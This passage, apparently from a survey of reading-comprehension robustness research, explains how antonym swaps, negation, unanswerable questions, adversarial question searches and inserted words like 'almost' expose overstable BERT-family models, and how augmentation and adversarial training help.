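BERT scored 2.1 points lower than usual on these questions, and RoBERTa scored slightly higher than usual. Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci suggest that RoBERTa learned more about antonyms from its training text, which was ten times as large as BERT's. This agrees with the CheckList results, but the evidence is weak because a score on only 185 questions is uncertain by about three points, which is more than BERT's drop. Also, when Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci gave BERT an extra component for counting from one to five, its score on the antonym questions rose by 4.8 points, although counting has nothing to do with antonyms.

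DistilBERT is a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, so it is unlikely to be better at distinguishing antonyms than BERT is. Its good score on these questions probably means that few of them depend on the antonym. A passage can contain "old" and a question "new" without the answer depending on the difference. CheckList's templates avoid this problem, because a model that confuses "taller" with "shorter" will name the wrong person.

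### Training on opposite questions

If few ordinary training examples require a model to distinguish a word from its antonym, a program can add examples that do. In *Logic-Guided Data Augmentation and Regularization for Consistent Question Answering*, Asai and Hajishirzi (2020) turned existing comparison questions into their opposites and changed the answers to match.

The span-model experiment used HotpotQA, whose questions draw on more than one Wikipedia paragraph. Its comparison questions name both candidates, as in "Who has more scope of profession, B. Reeves Eason or Albert S. Rogell?" Eason was a director, actor and screenwriter, while Rogell was only a director, so the answer is Eason. RoBERTa got this right, but it also answered "Eason" when asked who had *less* scope.

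The program creates an opposite question by replacing a word with its antonym, or by adding or removing "not". Annotators went through the most frequent adjectives and verbs in two other datasets and wrote 64 antonym pairs, including "more" and "less", "younger" and "older", and "increase" and "decrease". To find the new answer, the program matches the names in the question with the titles of the paragraphs. If it finds two candidates and one was the old answer, the other becomes the new answer.

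This produced 3,538 additional training examples, compared with about 90,000 original ones. Asai and Hajishirzi measured F1 on the ordinary comparison questions, and also how often a model's answers to a question and its opposite broke the rule that they should be different candidates:

| RoBERTa on HotpotQA comparison questions | F1 | Pairs with inconsistent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original training data | 75.5 | 65.2% |
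| With opposite questions | 78.0 | 6.3% |
| With opposite questions and consistency loss | 76.9 | 7.2% |

The model had ignored the reversal in about two thirds of the pairs, but training on a small amount of extra data nearly eliminated this error. It also improved the score on ordinary questions, which distractor training did not do in most of the experiments with BiDAF and ELECTRA-small.

The consistency loss in the last row is an additional penalty during training. For a question q with the right answer a, and its opposite q′ with the right answer a′, the penalty is

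L = |log P(a | q, passage) − log P(a′ | q′, passage)|

If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 for the original question but 0.3 for the opposite one, the penalty is log 3, or about 1.1. If it gives both right answers 0.3, the penalty is zero, although the model may be wrong both times. The penalty therefore encourages equal confidence in the two right answers, while accuracy depends on the ordinary loss. The penalty helped on two other datasets, where models choose from a fixed set of answers, but on HotpotQA the relabelled questions worked slightly better without it.

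The inconsistency rate of 65.2% seems high for an encoder that failed only 17.0% of the "taller" cases. Negation probably explains much of the difference, because many of the opposite questions on HotpotQA contain "not". In one example, RoBERTa named the same plant both when asked which species is native to Asia and when asked which is not. Bartolo and colleagues' results support this explanation, since their SQuAD-only RoBERTa failed 85.9% of the CheckList cases with a negation in the question, such as "Who is not an advisor?". Training on AdversarialQA reduced that to 0.3%, so two quite different sources of training questions fixed a similar fault.

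Asai and Hajishirzi also tested whether the logic mattered or whether any extra data would have helped. They replaced words with synonyms instead of antonyms, which leaves the answer unchanged. On WIQA, a set of questions about cause and effect, inconsistency was 12.3% with the synonym examples, 12.0% without extra data and 6.0% with logic-guided examples. On QuaRel, a multiple-choice dataset, most of the improvement also occurred with synonyms, as inconsistency fell from 19.2% to 14.5% with them and to 13.5% with logic-guided examples. They did not report this comparison for HotpotQA, though 3,538 examples are too few to explain such a large change by their number alone.

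The HotpotQA program reverses each question only once. A model could fit these examples by learning to pick the other candidate whenever it sees "not", "less" or a word from the antonym list, but that rule fails on "less pessimistic". For WIQA, Asai and Hajishirzi included double reversals, in which the program changes both the cause and the effect in a question to their opposites and keeps the original answer. Doing the same for comparison questions would give a span model the examples it needs for the "pessimistic" test, where one reversal changes the answer and a second restores it.

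## Changing the question: antonyms and swapped names

HotpotQA's comparison questions name two candidates, so reversing the question makes the other candidate the right answer. Most questions have no second candidate. If a passage says only that Anna Berg bought a boat, "Who sold the boat?" has no answer, and a model that still returns "Anna Berg" is overstable. SQuAD 2.0 contains tens of thousands of unanswerable questions like this one.

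### How people write unanswerable questions

For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues gave crowdworkers whole Wikipedia articles and asked them to write up to five questions per paragraph that the paragraph could not answer. The instructions suggested changing a detail in an existing question. In their example, "What is decentralization according to the United Nations Development Programme?" becomes "What is decentralization according to the local government?". The paragraph mentions local government but gives only the UN's definition, which the worker highlights as the plausible wrong answer.

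The researchers sorted 100 of the unanswerable development questions by hand:

| Why the question has no answer | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped name, number or date | the passage gives a projection from the third report, the question asks about the fourth | 21% |
| Antonym | rainforest "spread out" in the passage, "decline" in the question | 20% |
| Phrase that excludes what the passage says | a fee waived for some subscribers, a service given away "unconditionally" | 15% |
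| Negation added or removed | pharmacies outsource some work, the question asks what they have never outsourced | 9% |
| Impossible condition | troops left a city and came back, the question asks when they left for good | 4% |
| Other information the passage lacks | what caused the Black Death, but not who discovered the bacterium | 24% |
| Answerable after all | – | 7% |

Antonyms, negations and swaps account for half the sample, though with 100 questions the larger shares are uncertain by about eight percentage points. The last row contains questions with errors in the data, where a model loses marks for a correct answer.

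The wrong answers that workers highlighted were plausible enough to mislead both models and people. When the best of three models wrongly answered an unanswerable question, it returned exactly the highlighted span 54.9% of the time. People who made the same mistake chose that span 46.4% of the time.

Unanswerable questions are much easier for models to spot when a program made them than when a person did. Rajpurkar and colleagues also trained and tested the models on questions edited by the AddSent rules. The best model scored 89.6 F1 on that data and 67.6 on SQuAD 2.0, so a model that learns to reject a program's edits may still miss unanswerable questions written by people.

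Questions from people who want to know something often lack an answer for other reasons. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) sorted 800 unanswerable questions by cause, including false premises and failures to retrieve the right article. SQuAD 2.0 is therefore a better test of whether a model notices small changes of wording than of how well it would handle questions from search engine users.

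### Replacing the verb

A tester can also edit an answerable question and see whether the model's answer changes. In *Does it care what you asked?*, Rychalska, Basaj and colleagues (2018) replaced each verb in the SQuAD development questions with a WordNet antonym, or with a random verb if WordNet had none, and negated auxiliaries such as "is". In "How many teams participate in the Notre Dame Bookstore Basketball tournament?", "participate" became "drop out", and in "Which art museum does Notre Dame administer?", "does" became "doesn't".

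Their model, a 2017 span model built on recurrent networks, gave the same answer to the edited question in 90.5% of cases. They counted answers with slightly different spans, such as "18th" and "18th overall", as the same. The model's average certainty was 0.61 on the original questions and 0.60 on the edited ones.

The model's attention layer assigns a weight to each question word, and Rychalska and colleagues concluded from these weights that the model had learned to discount verbs. Most of that effect comes from auxiliaries, whose weights averaged 0.63. Other verbs averaged 4.16, not far below nouns at 5.43. The weights could therefore explain why the model missed "doesn't", but they are a weaker explanation for why it missed "drop out".

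The researchers' other explanation is more convincing. In a typical SQuAD passage, a particular noun appears in only one sentence, so the nouns in the question are enough to find the answer, and training gives the model little reason to compare verbs. Basaj, Rychalska and colleagues (2018) tested the same model in a companion study, *How much should you ask?* They took 800 questions that the model answered correctly and deleted words one at a time, starting with the least influential. About a third of the questions could be cut to a single word and still get a correct answer. "What type of rock is found at the Grand Canyon?" still produced "sedimentary" when only "type" remained. The criterion was generous, since any span sharing one word with the reference answer counted as correct, but a model that can find the answer from one keyword can easily ignore a change to another.

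### What one word does to the scores

The start and end scores show how a model can register a changed word and still give the same answer. Take the passage "Anna Berg bought the boat in Oslo. Tom painted the house." and these invented scores, each a start score plus an end score:

| Candidate | Who bought the boat in Oslo? | Who sold the boat in Oslo? | Who bought the boat in Lima? |
|---|---|---|---|
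| Anna Berg | 5.0 + 5.0 = 10.0 | 4.0 + 4.0 = 8.0 | 4.5 + 4.5 = 9.0 |
| Tom | 2.5 + 2.5 = 5.0 | 2.0 + 2.0 = 4.0 | 1.5 + 2.0 = 3.5 |
| No answer | 3.0 + 3.0 = 6.0 | 3.5 + 3.5 = 7.0 | 2.0 + 2.0 = 4.0 |
| Probability of "Anna Berg" | 98% | 72% | 99% |

The probabilities come from a softmax over the three totals, ignoring all other spans. Changing "bought" to "sold" lowers the total for "Anna Berg" by two points, because the sentence no longer matches the question as well. But "who", "boat" and "Oslo" still support her as the answer, and nothing in the edit favours Tom. The answer changes only if another candidate's total exceeds hers, and the total for "no answer" is still one point lower.

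In the last column, her score also falls, but her probability rises to 99% because the alternatives' scores fall further. An edit that removes some of the support for an answer can therefore make a model more confident in it.

Without the "no answer" row, as in a model trained on the first version of SQuAD, her probability would be 99% for "bought" and 98% for "sold". Softmax only compares the available spans, so the two-point loss barely changes the probability. The steady certainty that Rychalska and colleagues measured therefore doesn't prove that the verb had no effect inside their model.

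### Searching for questions that keep the old answer

Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, tested models that can abstain. "Undersensitivity" is their name for overstability. They searched through many edits of each question for one that left the model's answer unchanged, rather than making a single edit. The passage in their main example says that the Spanish attacked Fort Caroline and renamed it San Mateo. BERT-large gave "San Mateo" a probability of 98% when asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to after the attack, and 99% when asked what Robert Oppenheimer was renamed to.

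The search works as follows:

1. A program replaces a name in the question with another of the same type, such as one place with another. In a second version of the test, it replaces a word with another of the same part of speech, such as "patronized" with "betrayed". The replacements come from the Wikipedia passages in the SQuAD 2.0 training set, which supply about 5,000 names of each type.
2. The model answers each altered question. The search succeeds if

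   P(old answer | altered question) > P(old answer | original question)

3. If none succeeds, the program keeps the five altered questions with the highest probability for the old answer and makes another replacement in each. It repeats this up to a fixed limit.

In the invented example, "Lima" would meet the condition in step 2, but "sold" would not, even though the model gives the same answer to both questions. The condition therefore leaves out many cases that Rychalska and colleagues would have counted.

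The researchers report the share of questions for which the search finds at least one success, leaving out questions where the model abstained to begin with:

| Model and training data | What the program replaces | Candidates per step | Replacements | Successful searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, SQuAD 2.0 | words | 32 | one | over 60% |
| BERT-large, SQuAD 2.0 | names | 32 | one | 34% |
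| BERT, SQuAD 1.1 | names | 32 | one | 70% |
| BERT-large, SQuAD 2.0 | names | 256 | up to six | 54.7% |
| RoBERTa, SQuAD 2.0 | names | 256 | up to six | 34.5% |

With a larger search, the rate for word replacements reached 95%. On NewsQA, a set of questions about CNN articles, BERT-base's rate for swapped names was 37.3% with 256 candidates per step.

These figures count a question as a failure if any of its altered versions fools the model, so they don't give the share of altered versions that do. The 34% in the second row, for example, comes from 32 attempts per question. If every question were equally vulnerable, a success rate of 1.3% per attempt would produce it, since 1 − 0.987³² is about 34%. If instead 34% of the questions failed on every attempt and the rest on none, the rate per attempt would also be 34%.

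Vulnerability seems to be quite concentrated, with some questions failing quickly while others withstand a long search. Raising the search budget from 32 to 256 candidates per step increased BERT-large's rate from 44.0% to 54.7%. If all questions were equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, eight times as many attempts would have raised it to about 99%.

Different models also tend to be vulnerable on the same questions. Where the search succeeded against RoBERTa, it also succeeded against BERT 90.7% of the time. But the exact wording that worked on RoBERTa worked on BERT in only 17.5% of cases, so testing a new model on a fixed list of altered questions would underestimate its weakness.

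BERT also gave its original answers to the vulnerable questions a lower average probability, 72.9% compared with 83.8% for the others, and those answers were less often correct. The search starts from whatever span the model returns, so in some successful searches the model keeps an answer that was already wrong.

#### Are the altered questions sound?

Replacing words at random can produce nonsense, or a question with the same answer as before. Welbl and colleagues inspected 100 successful cases of each kind:

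| | Words replaced | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Different answer or none | 51% | 84% |
| Syntax error | 10% | 6% |
| Makes no sense | 24% | 5% |
| Same answer as before | 15% | 5% |

One edit changed "annual carriage fees" to "every year carriage fees" in a question whose answer stayed the same. A sound edit changed "the United States" to "Tuvalu" in a question about when the United States withdrew from the Bretton Woods Accord.

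Discounting the success rates by these shares lowers them from 95% to about 48% for words and from 54.7% to about 46% for names. Most of the gap between the two kinds of edit therefore comes from faulty questions. The discounted rates may be somewhat low, because the search stops at its first success and might have found a sound question later.

### When a model has no way to refuse

A model trained only on answerable questions must return a span. It has no correct response to "Who sold the boat?", so counting "Anna Berg" as an error seems unfair. This objection applies to the 90.5% that Rychalska and colleagues reported. It also applies to the 70% for SQuAD 1.1 in the search experiment, a figure that Welbl and colleagues call difficult to interpret. Both figures show that the edit did not redirect the model to another span, but often no other span would have been better.

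The objection does not apply to models trained on SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions. BERT trained on this dataset still kept its old answer, with higher probability than before, in 34% of the searches that used the least computation. That is half the rate for SQuAD 1.1, so training on unanswerable questions helps considerably.

The option to abstain helps little unless the model also learns in training when to use it. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, trained BERT-base separately on five datasets that all included unanswerable questions, so every model could abstain. They then negated the test questions, as in "Who wasn't the Norse leader?". The model trained on SQuAD 2.0 kept its old answer less than 3% of the time, while the other four kept theirs between 48% and 94% of the time.

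The good result for SQuAD 2.0 may come from a shortcut. Sen and Saffari point out that between 85% and 89% of its questions with "n't" or "never" have no answer. A model can therefore do well by abstaining whenever it sees one of those words. Ruling this out would require negated questions that the passage does answer, such as "Who wasn't at the meeting?" for a passage that lists the absentees.

A model that has learned to refuse may also do it too often. Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, added distractor sentences to passages with answerable questions and compared RoBERTa models trained on the two versions of SQuAD:

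| RoBERTa, answerable questions | Trained on SQuAD 1.1 | Trained on SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first, then a wrong span | 24.5% | 8.0% |
| Right at first, then abstains | – | 20.5% |
| F1 with a distractor | 70.5 | 58.0 |
| F1 with a distractor, abstaining not allowed | 70.5 | 75.1 |

The model trained on SQuAD 2.0 chose a wrong span far less often, but it frequently abstained instead of giving the right answer. When Tran and colleagues forced it to choose a span, it beat the other model by 4.6 points. It had learned something useful about near-matches, but it often responded to them by abstaining, which lowered its ordinary score.

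### Training on altered questions, and the cost

Welbl and colleagues tried two defences against their own search. Both add altered questions to the training data and label them as having no answer. In data augmentation, the program replaces names at random. In adversarial training, it runs a short search and uses the questions that fool the current model. The total loss is

L = L(original questions) + λ · L(altered questions)

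with λ = 0.25 for SQuAD 2.0, so the altered questions carry a quarter of the weight.

| Model | Searches that succeed, 32 candidates | Searches that succeed, 256 candidates | F1, answerable | F1, unanswerable | F1, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, SQuAD 2.0 | 44.0% | 54.7% | 77.1 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| With data augmentation | 4.5% | 18.9% | 72.2 | 80.7 | 76.5 |
| With adversarial training | 11.0% | 28.3% | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.7 |
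| BERT-base, NewsQA | 34.2% | 37.3% | 53.1 | 61.6 | 54.8 |
| With data augmentation | 7.1% | 20.8% | 53.6 | 62.1 | 55.3 |
| With adversarial training | 20.1% | 29.1% | 50.4 | 67.1 | 53.9 |

Welbl and colleagues conclude that data augmentation is the better defence and doesn't reduce ordinary performance, but on SQuAD 2.0 the second claim depends on how many questions are unanswerable. Half the test questions are, so a gain of 4.7 points on unanswerable questions offsets a loss of 4.9 on answerable ones, and the overall score stays at 76.5. If only one in ten were unanswerable, overall F1 would fall from about 77 to 73 with data augmentation, but only to 76.5 with adversarial training, which still halves the success rate of the larger search. On NewsQA, adversarial training lowers F1 on answerable questions by 2.7 points, while data augmentation causes no loss.

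Part of the improvement on SQuAD 2.0 could therefore come from the model abstaining more readily. A developer can get some of the same effect without retraining by raising the threshold a span must exceed to be chosen over "no answer".

The defences also helped against names that never appeared in training, so the models had not simply memorised the replacement names. With these new names, the larger search succeeded against 51.7% of questions for the ordinary BERT-large, 20.7% after data augmentation and 23.8% after adversarial training. Both this test and the questions added to the training data used only swapped names, so the results don't show whether the defences also help against swapped verbs or antonyms.

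An experiment in which every question has an answer gives better evidence that the models learned to read questions more closely. The researchers trained BERT-base on SQuAD 1.1 passages that contain only one person, one date or one number, depending on what the question asks for. A model can answer all of these by type alone. The test passages contain several candidates of the right type, so it has to use the rest of the question:

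| F1 on passages with several candidates | Person | Date | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on passages with one candidate | 63.1 | 58.2 | 48.0 |
| The same, with altered questions added | 66.6 | 65.6 | 58.9 |
| Trained and tested on the same mix of passages | 78.1 | 81.7 | 80.5 |

Abstaining can't raise the score on this test, but the altered questions still closed about a quarter to a third of the gap between the first and last rows. They probably helped because the model learns from a question about the wrong name that a span of the right type can still be wrong. It could not have learned this from the original training passages. Data augmentation also raised BERT-large from 66.0 to 70.3 F1 on AddSent, although the training included no distractor sentences.

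## Words that cancel an event: "almost", "couldn't" and similar insertions

Changing a name or verb in a question often makes it unanswerable, but an insertion in the passage can change the correct answer. In the main example from Schlegel and colleagues, Naomi Daniel curls in a goal from 26 metres and Amanda Collins then scores from 23. The question is who scored the farthest goal, and the answer is Daniel. If the passage says that Daniel *almost* curled in a goal, she didn't score and the answer is Collins.

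A model that picks the name next to the largest number will still return "Naomi Daniel". Schlegel and colleagues call such an edit a semantics-altering modification (SAM). It keeps nearly all of a sentence's wording but changes what the sentence says, and with it the right answer. They took six categories from the linguistics literature:

| Category | What Naomi Daniel did |
|---|---|
| None (original) | curled in a goal |
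| Modal negation | couldn't curl in a goal |
| Adverbial modification | almost curled in a goal |
| Implicit negation | was prevented from curling in a goal |
| Explicit negation | didn't succeed in curling in a goal |
| Polarity reversing | lacked the nerve to curl in a goal |
| Negated polarity preserving | wouldn't find the opportunity to curl in a goal |

The last two names refer to phrases that determine whether an event happened. "Lacked the nerve to" contains no negative word but still means she didn't score. "Found the opportunity to" suggests that she did, so negating it implies she didn't.

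### A program that writes match reports

A program could insert "almost" into existing SQuAD passages, but someone would then have to check by hand how each insertion affected the answer. Schlegel and colleagues instead generated football reports from scratch, so that they had a record of every event and could compute the right answer before and after an edit. The generator works in four steps:

1. It makes an event plan that suits the question. For "Who scored the farthest goal?", the report needs at least two goals, and the goal to be cancelled must be farther out than the other.
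2. It fills the plan with random details, such as one player scoring from 26 metres and another from 23, and adds other events for variety.
3. It picks a sentence template for each event, with slots for the player, the verb, the distance and the inserted words.
4. It uses a grammar of 230 rules to fill the slots with varied phrases. Some depend on position, since "After the kickoff" can only open the first sentence.

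The constraints in the first step guarantee that the edit changes the answer. If the program cancelled the nearer goal, Daniel would still have scored the farthest one. If it cancelled the only goal, the question would have no answer.

Other questions ask who scored first or last, when the second goal came, who scored before a certain player was fouled, or which of two players assisted the earlier goal. According to Schlegel's doctoral thesis, *Emerging Evaluation Paradigms in Natural Language Understanding* (2021), the 25 templates and the grammar come from real match reports in the news and on Wikipedia. Each generated report has six sentences and about 174 words, and contains on average 10.8 different names and 6.9 numbers that could be answers.

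The researchers compared the generated reports with real summaries of American football games from an existing dataset, using an index of features that correlate with human judgements of writing quality. The generated reports scored 0.65 and the real summaries 0.68. The features include the similarity of neighbouring sentences, so the index probably wouldn't detect that "lacked the nerve to curl in a goal" is odd in a match report.

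### Three versions of each passage

A model trained on Wikipedia questions may never have had to compare distances in a football report. If it gets the modified passage wrong, the word "almost" may not be the reason. Schlegel and colleagues therefore test each question on three versions of the passage:

| Version | Sentence about Daniel | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original (baseline) | she curled in a goal from 26 metres | Naomi Daniel |
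| Modified (intervention) | she almost curled in a goal from 26 metres | Amanda Collins |
| Control | removed | Amanda Collins |

The control passage omits Daniel's sentence, so the model can find the correct answer, Collins, without interpreting "almost". If it fails on the control too, its failure on the modified passage is weak evidence that it mishandles "almost".

Domain Independent Consistency Evaluation (DICE) counts only the triples in which the model gets both the original and the control right. If B⁺, I⁺ and C⁺ are the sets of triples with a correct answer on the baseline, intervention and control passages, then

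DICE = |B⁺ ∩ I⁺ ∩ C⁺| / |B⁺ ∩ C⁺|

Suppose a model answers both the original and the control correctly in 80 of 100 triples, and also answers the modified passage correctly in 12 of those 80. Its DICE score is 12/80, or 15%. The other 20 triples don't count, even if the model answers some of their modified passages correctly.

An answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer and has no more than five words. A model that returns "from 26 metres" instead of "26 metres" is therefore not marked wrong for the extra word.

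#### What the score leaves out

A DICE score doesn't show how many triples it is based on. Schlegel's thesis gives the example of two imaginary models. The first solves both the original and the control in 10% of triples, and gets 75% of those right after the modification. The second solves both in 50% of triples, and gets half of those right after the modification. With 1,000 triples, the first model gets 75 modified versions right and the second gets 250, yet the first has the higher DICE score. In Schlegel's own results, however, models with higher DICE scores also tended to solve more originals and controls.

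The number of qualifying triples also determines how precise a score is, and the published 95% margins of error allow us to estimate it:

n ≈ 1.96² × p(1 − p) / margin²

Judging by the margins of error, roughly 500 of the 4,200 triples qualified for BERT-base trained on SQuAD, which scored 13% ± 3, but only about 40 qualified for BiDAF trained on another dataset, which scored 18% ± 12.

BERT-base had so few because it answered only 19% of the original passages correctly. Picking a random candidate of the right type, such as any person for a "who" question, is correct 14% of the time. Some of BERT-base's correct answers on the originals may therefore come from luck or a shortcut.

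A model can pass the control by using a shortcut. If it always picks the name next to the largest distance, it answers "Naomi Daniel" on the original and "Amanda Collins" on the control, so it qualifies. It then fails on the modified passage and gets a DICE score of 0%. That score correctly shows that the model ignored "almost", but qualifying doesn't prove that it understood the question.

A model could also fail for a reason unrelated to the inserted words. The modified passage has one more sentence than the control, and this extra sentence acts as a distractor. The model might choose an answer from any sentence with a name, a goal and a large distance.

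### Scores of twelve models

Schlegel and colleagues trained twelve model configurations on each of four datasets (SQuAD, HotpotQA, NewsQA and DROP), which gave 48 models. Three of the configurations are versions of T5, which generates its answer instead of choosing a span. DROP questions often require arithmetic, but the researchers kept only those with a single span as the answer.

| Model | F1 on SQuAD | DICE, trained on SQuAD | DICE, HotpotQA | DICE, NewsQA | DICE, DROP | Average DICE |
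|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 76.9 | 12 | 4 | 13 | 18 | 11 |
| BERT-base | 84.9 | 13 | 17 | 13 | 10 | 13 |
| BERT-large | 89.4 | 15 | 14 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| RoBERTa-base | 89.9 | 8 | 17 | 14 | 20 | 15 |
| RoBERTa-large | 93.3 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 20 | 18 |
| ALBERT-base | 90.3 | 10 | 17 | 11 | 18 | 14 |
| ALBERT-large | 92.1 | 18 | 12 | 17 | 18 | 16 |
| ALBERT-xl | 93.5 | 19 | 21 | 29 | 40 | 27 |
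| ALBERT-xxl | 94.4 | 29 | 29 | 25 | 23 | 27 |
| T5-small | 85.8 | 13 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| T5-base | 90.6 | 16 | 20 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
| T5-large | 93.1 | 21 | 29 | 16 | 8 | 20 |

The overall average is 19% across all qualifying triples, so models that qualified more often carry more weight. The unweighted mean of the twelve averages is about 17%. A program that picks a random name or number scores 5%, so RoBERTa-base trained on SQuAD, at 8% ± 3, was barely above guessing.

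ALBERT-xl trained on DROP scored highest, at 40%. The next highest score in the table is 29%, and the larger ALBERT-xxl reached only 23% with the same training data. Part of the 40% could be luck, because the researchers seem to have trained each model only once, and RoBERTa's results on the CheckList intensifier test varied widely between training runs. The three-point margin of error covers the choice of test cases but not this variation.

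People answered 87% ± 7 of 100 modified passages correctly. Schlegel and colleagues treat this as a worst-case estimate of the human DICE score, which assumes that people would have answered every original and control correctly. If people got some of those wrong, the affected triples would drop out of the calculation and the score would probably rise, because a reader who misunderstands a question is likely to get all three versions wrong. Even by this estimate, people did more than twice as well as the best model.

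#### The effect of model size

Larger encoders did better. Among the transformer models, average DICE had a rank correlation of 0.93 with effective size, which counts the parameters ALBERT shares between layers once for each use. The researchers found no other design choice that made a considerable difference. A more varied training set did not help. ALBERT-xl scored 20% when trained on a mix of all four datasets, similar in size to the individual ones, compared with an average of 27% when trained on one dataset at a time.

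Schlegel and colleagues also argue that small gains on ordinary benchmarks can accompany large gains on these passages. From ALBERT-base to ALBERT-xxl, average F1 rose by 13% and average DICE by 93% in relative terms. Relative gains favour DICE because it starts so low. Trained on SQuAD, the two models scored 90.3 and 94.4 F1, so the distance to a perfect score shrank by 42%. Their failure rate on modified passages fell from 90% to 71%, a reduction of only 21%.

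### Which insertions are hardest

Explicit negation was the easiest category, with an average DICE score of 26%, and adverbial modification the hardest, with 14%. The original paper numbers explicit negation differently in its text and its example, but the thesis lists the scores by name and removes the doubt. The six categories can be arranged in three pairs whose example phrases have similar lengths:

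| No negative word | DICE | With "n't" | DICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost | 14 | couldn't | 20 |
| was prevented from | 20 | didn't succeed in | 26 |
| lacked the nerve to | 18 | wouldn't find the opportunity to | 23 |

In every pair, the category with "n't" scores five or six points higher, which suggests that the models respond slightly to an obvious sign of negation. The pattern is rough, because each category can contain phrases other than its example. It is still evidence against the idea that the modified sentence is only a distractor, since the inserted words would then make no difference.

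Schlegel and colleagues suggest that "almost" is harder because it usually expresses a finer distinction than "didn't". In *Not wacky vs. definitely wacky*, Lorge and Pierrehumbert (2023) tested language models such as BERT and RoBERTa, without task-specific training, on 24 words that include adverbs of degree. *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2023) summarises the problems they found, including weak separation between classes of adverbs and difficulty telling adverbs from negations.

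Confusing "almost" with "not" can't explain the football results by itself, because it would lead a model to the correct conclusion that Daniel didn't score. The weak separation between classes is more relevant, because it suggests that encoders represent the meaning of adverbs poorly in general.

Scores also fell as the number of cancelled events in a report rose, from 23% with one to 19% with two and 16% with three. The drop is surprisingly small. If a model had to process each insertion separately, with a 23% chance of success each time, it would get only about 1% of the reports with three insertions right. Some combinations of report and question are probably easy for a model however many events the program cancels.

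### Why the models ignore "almost"

When a model answered the original and control correctly but failed on the modified passage, it gave the original answer in 82% of cases. Combined with the average score, this means that out of 100 qualifying triples, the models got about 19 right, gave the original answer in about 66 and gave another wrong answer in about 15. Most of the failures are therefore cases of overstability, as defined earlier.

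Schlegel and colleagues conclude that the insertions did not confuse the models, because confused models would have chosen other wrong answers more often. This argument is weaker than it seems, because if a model can't interpret an inserted word, its span scores may hardly change and the old answer will still score highest.

The models' training data already contained these words. Expressions from the hardest category, adverbial modification, appeared in 5% of the training passages in SQuAD, 14% in HotpotQA, 5% in DROP and 22% in NewsQA.

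They then examined whether the words had ever mattered. From each dataset, they sampled 100 passages with "almost", "nearly" or "all but" within 100 characters of an answer. Schlegel read the 647 questions on these passages and judged whether the answer would change without the expression:

| Role of the expression | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removing it would change the answer | 1 | 0.2% |
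| Removing it would not change the answer | 522 | 80.7% |
| It is part of the question or the answer | 61 | 9.4% |
| The reference answer ignores it | 27 | 4.2% |
| The search found an unrelated use | 36 | 5.6% |

A second annotator labelled a fifth of the passages, and the two agreed well (Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). They disagreed only about whether a case was an unrelated use or had no effect on the answer.

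In the 27 questions where the reference answer ignores the expression, the training data reward the wrong behaviour. If the passage says "nearly half" and the reference answer is "half", a model that includes "nearly" loses exact-match credit. These questions outnumber those in which the expression changed the answer by 27 to 1, so if anything, a model learns in training that it can skip these words.

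The sample also allows a rough estimate for SQuAD. If 5% of its 87,599 training questions belong to passages with one of these expressions, that is about 4,400 questions. At a rate of one in 647, only about seven would depend on the expression. The rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single case. The true number could be zero or a few dozen, but either would be a tiny share of the training set.

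Other benchmarks seem to have the same gap. Earlier in the thesis, Schlegel reports on 50 questions from each of six datasets, including HotpotQA, NewsQA and DROP. None of the 300 questions depended on a word like "almost", and at most 4% of any dataset's questions involved negation.

#### Training on the generated reports

If missing examples are the cause, adding them should help. Schlegel and colleagues trained BERT-base on 12,000 original and 12,000 modified match reports, and tested it on reports with different sentence templates. Its DICE score was 98%, compared with 13% after training on SQuAD. Schlegel also found that 500 modified reports were enough for a model to learn to pass the test.

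A model could also score well because the program's reports follow predictable patterns. To find out how much these patterns reveal, the researchers trained two more models on the same reports with part of the text hidden. One could not see the question, and the other saw only the possible answers in the passage. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Method | Original | Modified | Control |
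|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on full reports | 81 | 79 | 76 |
| Trained without the question | 20 | 28 | 26 |
| Trained with only the possible answers visible | 29 | 5 | 1 |
| Random choice of the right type | 14 | 14 | 26 |
| Random choice | 6 | 5 | 8 |

A model that is given only the names and numbers in each report gets 29% of the originals right, about five times the rate of random choice, so the names and numbers contain patterns that help predict the answer. The model isn't given words like "almost", though, and it does no better than chance on the modified reports.

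The model without the question did better on modified reports than on originals, possibly because the program inserts these words only into events that matter for the question, so an "almost" helps the model rule out a wrong answer. Its score of 28% is still far below the 79% for the model with the full text, so most of that model's success requires both the question and the passage.

Neither hidden-text model can reveal a shortcut that uses both texts. A model could score well by ignoring every goal in a sentence with one of the inserted phrases, because in these reports such a phrase always cancels the event. This shortcut would fail on "Daniel almost immediately curled in a goal" or "Daniel didn't fail to curl in a goal", where Daniel does score. Adding such sentences to the test would show whether the model had learned what the phrases mean or only to skip sentences that contain them.

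The result shows that BERT-base is large enough to handle these insertions, at least in football reports, which supports the explanation that ordinary training data lack useful examples. But missing examples can't explain why models trained on the same SQuAD questions range from 8% to 29%. Larger encoders either learned more from pretraining or made better use of the few examples in SQuAD.

The researchers also checked the training data only for the hardest category. They did not count how often words such as "couldn't" decide an answer in the same four datasets. That count would strengthen the diagnosis, because models scored only 26% even on explicit negation.

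#### Extensions and later work

The thesis proposes other versions of the test. In one, a single word cancels an event by changing how two clauses relate, as when a shot flies towards the goal "without" going in. If a model can write its own answers, a tester could ask how many goals were scored in the match, and inserting "almost" would change the answer from two to one. If the model can abstain, the program could also cancel the only goal.

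In the original study, the researchers called for a large collection of natural passages with such modifications, to show whether training on them makes models more robust outside football reports. Their later work includes a review of the field, *A survey of methods for revealing and overcoming weaknesses* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2022). *Are Machine Reading Comprehension Systems Robust to Context Paraphrasing?* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2023) examines the opposite kind of edit, which rewords the passage but keeps its meaning.

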